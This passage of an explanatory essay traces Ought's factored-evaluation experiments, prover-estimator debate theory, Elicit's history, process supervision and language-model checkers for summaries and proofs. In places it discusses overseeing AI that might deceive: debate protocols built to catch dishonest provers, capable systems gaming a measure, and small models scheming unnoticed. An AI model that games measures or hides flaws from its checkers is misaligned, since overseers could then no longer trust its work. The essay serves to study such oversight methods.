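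In the logical example, the estimator can give "A" and "if A, then F" 50% each and add that exactly one of them is false, so that F is false too. To score, the prover would have to determine whether 50% is too high or too low for one of them. It can't, so on average it gains nothing. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a program written as one giant function, where a reviewer can be fairly sure there are bugs without being able to point to any.

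An honest prover knows whether each subclaim is true. If the estimator calls a true claim false, the prover can trace the error through the subclaims until the estimator contradicts itself or the human judge corrects it. The points at stake grow with every round, so the points won by exposing the error late still outweigh those lost earlier.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that honesty is the better strategy on average under these rules, provided several assumptions hold. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem. The most demanding assumption is that the argument is stable. This means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that these errors reverse the conclusion is at most ρ times ε, for some small number ρ. For example, suppose a conclusion rests on a majority of studies, and two thirds of them support it. Reversing it means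 overturning a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

An argument that needs all of its q subclaims to be true has a ρ of q, the highest value possible. A single error placed at random has only a 1-in-q chance of affecting any given subclaim, but it always makes the conclusion fail. Ought's weakest-link trees are arguments of this kind. The method still stops dishonest provers from winning with unstable arguments, but it stops honest ones too, so it rejects true claims that have no stable argument.

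The proof also assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim, that the two systems have similar abilities, and that the human judgments at the bottom are correct. The last assumption is a strong one, because Ought's judges disagreed widely about single steps. The number of subclaims, q, also has to stay small, because the bound on the estimator's work contains a factor of 2^(3q). This factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten.

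In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the proof but did not think the method solved her original examples. Her problem was to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a method can always avoid accepting the obfuscated ones by rejecting both kinds. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Nobody knows how often such arguments exist for the questions people care about.

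A later theoretical paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), quantifies how much harder unstable arguments make it to catch a lie. In its protocol, the opponent either wins the debate by showing that an argument is too unstable or picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If the original claim is false, the opponent catches the lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With 99 studies at each of three levels and a ρ of 4, that minimum is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions are enough to catch a lie 95% of the time. Checking everything would take 970,299 judgments.

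Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if it uses only human judgments and no information about how people reach them. For weakest-link trees, this means no such method can greatly reduce the number of judgments needed. For example, a depth-5 tree with three subclaims under every claim has 81 claims at the bottom, and ρ^d is 3^4, which is also 81.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, similarly concluded that spot checks on a single AI system with no opponent work if the conclusion still holds despite a small share of wrong answers. They suggested making human judgments more robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Asking more judges would not have helped with the high-school activists, because every judge had the same misleading quotes.

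*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes an attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear improvement. The prover barely changed its behaviour, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blamed a mismatch between the rules' incentives and what models learn in training, and argued that scale alone did not explain the failure. But their largest model had only eight billion parameters, so they could not rule out that more capable models would learn. They also kept the trees shallow and built no arguments with hidden flaws, so they did not test the method on the problem it was designed to solve.

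## Why Ought stopped and built Elicit, and what came after

Ought wrote in 2020 that it had ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. It never tested the improvements it proposed in its January 2020 report. During 2020 Ought built Elicit, at first a tool for judgmental forecasting, which relies mainly on human judgment because there is too little data for a statistical model. Users of the early Elicit did most of the thinking themselves. They broke a question into parts, attached probabilities and notes to ranges of outcomes, and compared the resulting curve with their intuitions.

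Ought didn't focus on forecasting for long. During 2021 it turned Elicit into a research assistant, in which language models find academic papers, answer questions about them and summarise the findings. In its *AMA*, a public "ask me anything" session in August 2022, Ought explained that the bottleneck for many forecasts was the research behind them, not the forecasting software. Ought reported that Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users in April 2022 and about 10,000 that August.

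In September 2023 Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Ought (2023) announced that it had sold Elicit's intellectual property to the new company and that most of its staff had moved there. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, but wrote that it might resume activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors. Ought's homepage still describes a non-profit research lab and invites donations, but the newest entry in its *Updates* is about the spin-off.

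Elicit raised $9 million in 2023 and later another $22 million, at a valuation of $100 million. On its homepage, *AI for research & decision-making*, the company lists new features up to 30 September 2026 and claims more than five million users. Its main product is now a research agent that gathers evidence from papers, public data and a customer's own documents, and writes reports with a citation for every claim.

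### The reasons Ought gave

In 2020 Ought presented forecasting as a good place to pursue the same goal, without announcing that factored evaluation had failed. Its *Judgmental forecasting today* argued that forecasts underpin almost all decisions and that nobody had a convincing way to train models to help with hard qualitative questions. Imitating people probably wouldn't take a model far beyond human ability, and reinforcement learning needs quick feedback, which a ten-year forecast can't provide. Ought expected to need "yet unproven approaches such as factored cognition, factored evaluation, or debate" to do better than humans, and it called forecasting a proving ground for them. It also thought human work was too expensive to make good reasoning widely available.

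By 2022 Ought was more critical of the experiments themselves. Ought recalled in the AMA that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism or implementing it correctly. It could have studied essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, Ought found it hard to tell whether the mechanism didn't work or a simpler task would have been a better test. The findings seemed to depend heavily on assumptions about the task, so they were unlikely to hold up in real use.

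In the claim-tree experiment, for example, the low accuracy could have come from dividing up the argument, from the 200-character limit, or from the difficulty of saying what a film critic thinks. Using arguments about arithmetic would have removed the last difficulty, but success with them would have been weak evidence that the method worked for the open-ended questions that interested Ought.

With a product, users make part of this choice for the researchers, because they arrive with questions they need answered. Ought also said it built a product because the team liked building things and got better feedback that way, and because it thought alignment research would have to move from theory to practice at some point, perhaps soon.

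Ought admitted that building Elicit had risks. It might learn nothing about alignment from building the features users wanted most, and users might have no use for an impressive research result. Models were then barely good enough to replace crowd workers, which limited what Ought could learn from them, and using a bigger model might sometimes be the best way to fix a product problem. Ought also worried that it might split up tasks that didn't need splitting. It thought these choices would be harder for a for-profit company, which Elicit became 13 months later.

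Neither account gives the claim-tree results as the reason for stopping. They probably contributed, since the AMA mentions film reviews and brittle findings, but that is an inference. Better language models may also have made human participants less attractive, but that is an inference too. The 2020 post mentions GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, only as an example of what imitation learning can do.

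Some readers had expected more results. Wei Dai asked in the comment under Evans's post whether this was Ought's final update, what had happened, and what it implied about alignment schemes that depend on factored cognition. Nobody replied there. The AMA later partly explained what had happened, but it left the question about alignment schemes open.

### Supervising the steps

Ought kept the idea of dividing up reasoning and based Elicit's design on it, calling the approach process supervision. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts this with outcome supervision, where training adjusts every part of a system to improve the final result. In process supervision, people break the task into steps they understand, and train or check each part on its own step. They trust the result because the steps make sense. Engineers could similarly expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they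 understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

Ought gave two arguments for working this way. Long-term questions may have no outcome to train on, and where success can be measured, a capable system may learn to game the measure, like Stuhlmüller's eye-surgery experts, who care only about their score.

In the AMA, Ought illustrated the approach with the question "Was this a double-blind study?", which matters when judging how much a medical trial proves. The question splits into whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were. The first part can be split again into whether there was a placebo and whether participants knew if they were receiving it. To answer the placebo question, a system can find the paragraphs that relate to placebos and check whether each one states that there was a placebo. A small model can do this check, giving a confidence level and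 pointing to the relevant words, and a person can verify its answer in seconds.

This example suits the method better than Ought's film reviews did, because a trial report often states in one sentence that there was a placebo, while a critic's attitude may be spread over a whole page. Ought had also chosen a question with a fairly standard breakdown. For a harder question, such as whether iron supplements would help a particular person, it sketched a longer process of searching for studies, discarding the unsuitable ones and reconciling the rest. It called this sketch far from great.

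In the terms Ought used in 2019, Elicit's design is mostly factored generation, because the system builds its answer out of partial answers. Ought had left generation partly because rebuilding an expert's skill from small pieces is wasted effort if a model can learn the whole task. Elicit faced the same problem because it had to compete with end-to-end training, in which all parts of a system learn together from the final result. Ought conceded that end-to-end training could almost always improve performance on any single measure, but it also changes what the parts do, until nobody can interpret them separately. Computer vision and language processing had already moved to end-to-end training. Ought hoped that trouble with early advanced AI would lead people to prefer process supervision for the most important uses, if somebody had learned to do it well by then.

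A questioner in the AMA objected that the small models might be misaligned too. Ought answered that smaller models are less likely to scheme unnoticed, and that well-specified tasks make it easier to collect feedback and search for failures. It did not expect to avoid end-to-end training completely.

The idea spread beyond Ought. *Thoughts on process based supervision* recounts that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took it up in an essay on aligning advanced AI. He cited Ought but mainly credited Christiano. In 2023 OpenAI compared two kinds of reward model, which score a model's solutions to maths problems. One was trained on feedback on each step, and the other on feedback on final answers only. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that the first was much more reliable, and that nobody knew how far this result would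 generalise beyond maths.

### The relay experiment and what people made of it

Meanwhile, critics had begun to cite Ought's work as evidence against factored cognition in general. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people are bad at splitting up intellectual problems, and that anyone who has worked in a company of more than a dozen people knows it. He gave the example of a business owner who knows what a contract is for and a lawyer who knows the law. Together they usually draft a worse contract than a business owner who is also an expert in contract law. He said no good general solution exists, even though solving such problems pays well. Wentworth called his post an uncharitable rant and wrote that his considered views were usually kinder.

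His experimental evidence was the programming relay that Ought ran from September to November 2018. Players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require mathematics and code. Each player had ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the code to someone new. Players started 40 puzzles and solved four. One chain reached 41 players without solving its puzzle, probably because of a single wrong line of code that nobody found. A participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing the whole ten minutes to read it. Players made the most progress when the previous person had left a small, self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

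The relay is weaker evidence than its result of four out of 40 suggests. The players spent a total of 48 hours on it, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and Ought estimated that one person working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Many of the chains therefore ended before using as much time as one person might need. Ought made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient. The project's leader later commented that the puzzles, the teams or the software could each have been to blame. In the AMA, Ought would make much the same complaint about its experiments.

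More importantly for factored evaluation, the relay tested whether players could produce a solution by working one after another. Each player could see the original puzzle and all the earlier notes, and nobody judged an isolated step of a finished argument. The wrong line of code shows that people can miss an error when they have to read everything in ten minutes, but factored evaluation would give each checker only a few lines and a statement of what those lines should do.

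Rohin Shah, whose newsletter had covered the claim-tree experiment, replied to Wentworth that he had predicted the relay's result before anyone played. He had expected one hard puzzle to take more than 250 person-hours. For an easier one, he thought the fifth player might ignore the notes and work out the answer alone, which is roughly what a participant told Wentworth had happened. But Shah was more hopeful about AI systems because they differ from human bureaucracies. Copies of one model needn't have competing personal aims. Designers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. And if each agent asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate an organisation of 2^100 agents, far larger than any that has existed.

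Wentworth accepted the argument about cooperation, but thought that if so much depended on it, testing it with people should be a high priority. He saw no reason to expect size alone to help, since human bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah agreed that size helps only if a small group already does at least slightly better than an individual. Wentworth also suspected that catchy but wrong arguments would spread upwards through a large tree even if everyone in it meant well. This applies to evaluation too. In Ought's 2019 game, a judge who fell for a misleading quotation passed it to the judge above. Neither side had data from AI systems, so they were left disagreeing about how closely such systems would resemble a company.

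### Language models as checkers

Language models have since made it possible to run something like Ought's experiment without human judges. At Elicit, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) used them in *Factored Verification* to look for hallucinations, or claims in a summary that the source text does not support. A model splits a summary into claims, and separate model calls estimate how likely each claim is to be correct given the source. The method multiplies these probabilities to score the whole summary. Five claims at 95% each give a score of 77%, whereas Ought's weakest-link rule would have given 95%. ChatGPT gave only a yes or no for each claim, so the two rules produce the same result, and a single "no" rejects the summary.

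George and Stuhlmüller tested the method on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a set of documents with both accurate and subtly wrong summaries. They set the threshold on a separate 1,000 items, avoiding a weakness of Ought's analysis.

| Method | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate check of each claim | 71.2% | 76.2% |
| Listing and checking all claims in one prompt | 63.3% | not reported |
| Reasoning about the whole summary | 61.2% | 75.5% |

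The comparison with the single prompt is the most useful because ChatGPT does the same work in both cases, but the single prompt doesn't separate it. Separating the work added about eight percentage points. For GPT-4, though, claim-by-claim checking beat ordinary reasoning by only 0.7 points, or 28 items out of 4,000, which could easily be chance. Stronger models may need less help of this kind.

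The checks were also too strict. George and Stuhlmüller read about a hundred of GPT-4's judgments on summaries of scientific abstracts, and agreed with all of its acceptances but only 66% of its rejections. Non-expert contractors agreed with one another on only 38% of unsupported claims; Ought's participants had also disagreed widely. Unlike in Ought's design, every checker in this study could read the source, so no claim could pass because the checker couldn't see the sentence that refuted it.

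A closer modern counterpart is *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model rewrites each mathematical proof as a set of modules. Each module contains its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them, written in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results that module relies on are correct, just as Ought's judges assumed that the subclaims were true. Another model call is used to pick out the serious objections from the error reports.

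One of their examples is a faulty proof for a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An earlier lemma shows that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The checker detected the error because it had the exact wording of the earlier lemma. Ought's judges had missed a similar gap in the argument about the film banned in China.

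Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with asking the same model to check the whole proof at once. One of their three test sets was *Hard2Verify* (2025), which contains 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, with 1,860 steps that people have marked as correct or incorrect. It uses the weakest-link rule, counting a solution as correct only if every step is. The rule suits proofs better than film reviews because one false step invalidates a proof. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right in this set, but only four of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

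On these solutions, with GPT-5.4 mini as the checker, both methods eventually found around 90% of the wrong steps, but checking by module raised fewer false alarms. Its advantage was larger on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected. It found clearly more of those errors and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. Some of those objections may have been right, since the authors had disclosed only the errors they knew about. Checking by module also did better on the third set, which had only 16 research-level proofs.

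Barkallah and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency to perform worse as their input gets longer. In their tests, the modules stayed about the same size however long the proof was. Ought limited what its judges could read for a different reason, which was to imitate overseers who know less than the experts they oversee. The model in these tests could read the entire proof, but it did worse that way.

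It is still hard to decide how strict a checker should be. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes model checkers that accept wrong steps when they are too lenient and reject correct ones when they are too critical. Ought faced the same trade-off when it chose a percentile. Barkallah and colleagues ran their procedure up to eight times and rejected a step if any run objected. This resembles the veto that worked best for Ought, and it can also reject a sound argument because of one mistaken objection. The extra call that discards minor objections is meant to prevent this.

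Some checkers don't isolate the steps. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), a model judges one step at a time but sees the problem and the complete solution. That would have helped in Ought's example about high-school activists, where the judges needed remarks from elsewhere in the review. But the method is attractive for very long arguments because each judge has little to read, and showing the judge everything loses that advantage. Modules are a compromise, and they work in mathematics because a proof's author can state every premise that a step needs.

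The model that divides up the proof must still read all of it, as Ought's experts had to read the whole review. But in Ought's experiment the person arguing for a false claim also chose the pieces, whereas in these tests a separate model chose them. The errors in all three test sets were honest mistakes by mathematicians and by AI systems trying to solve the problem, so the results don't show how well the method would catch a flaw that a capable author had tried to hide.
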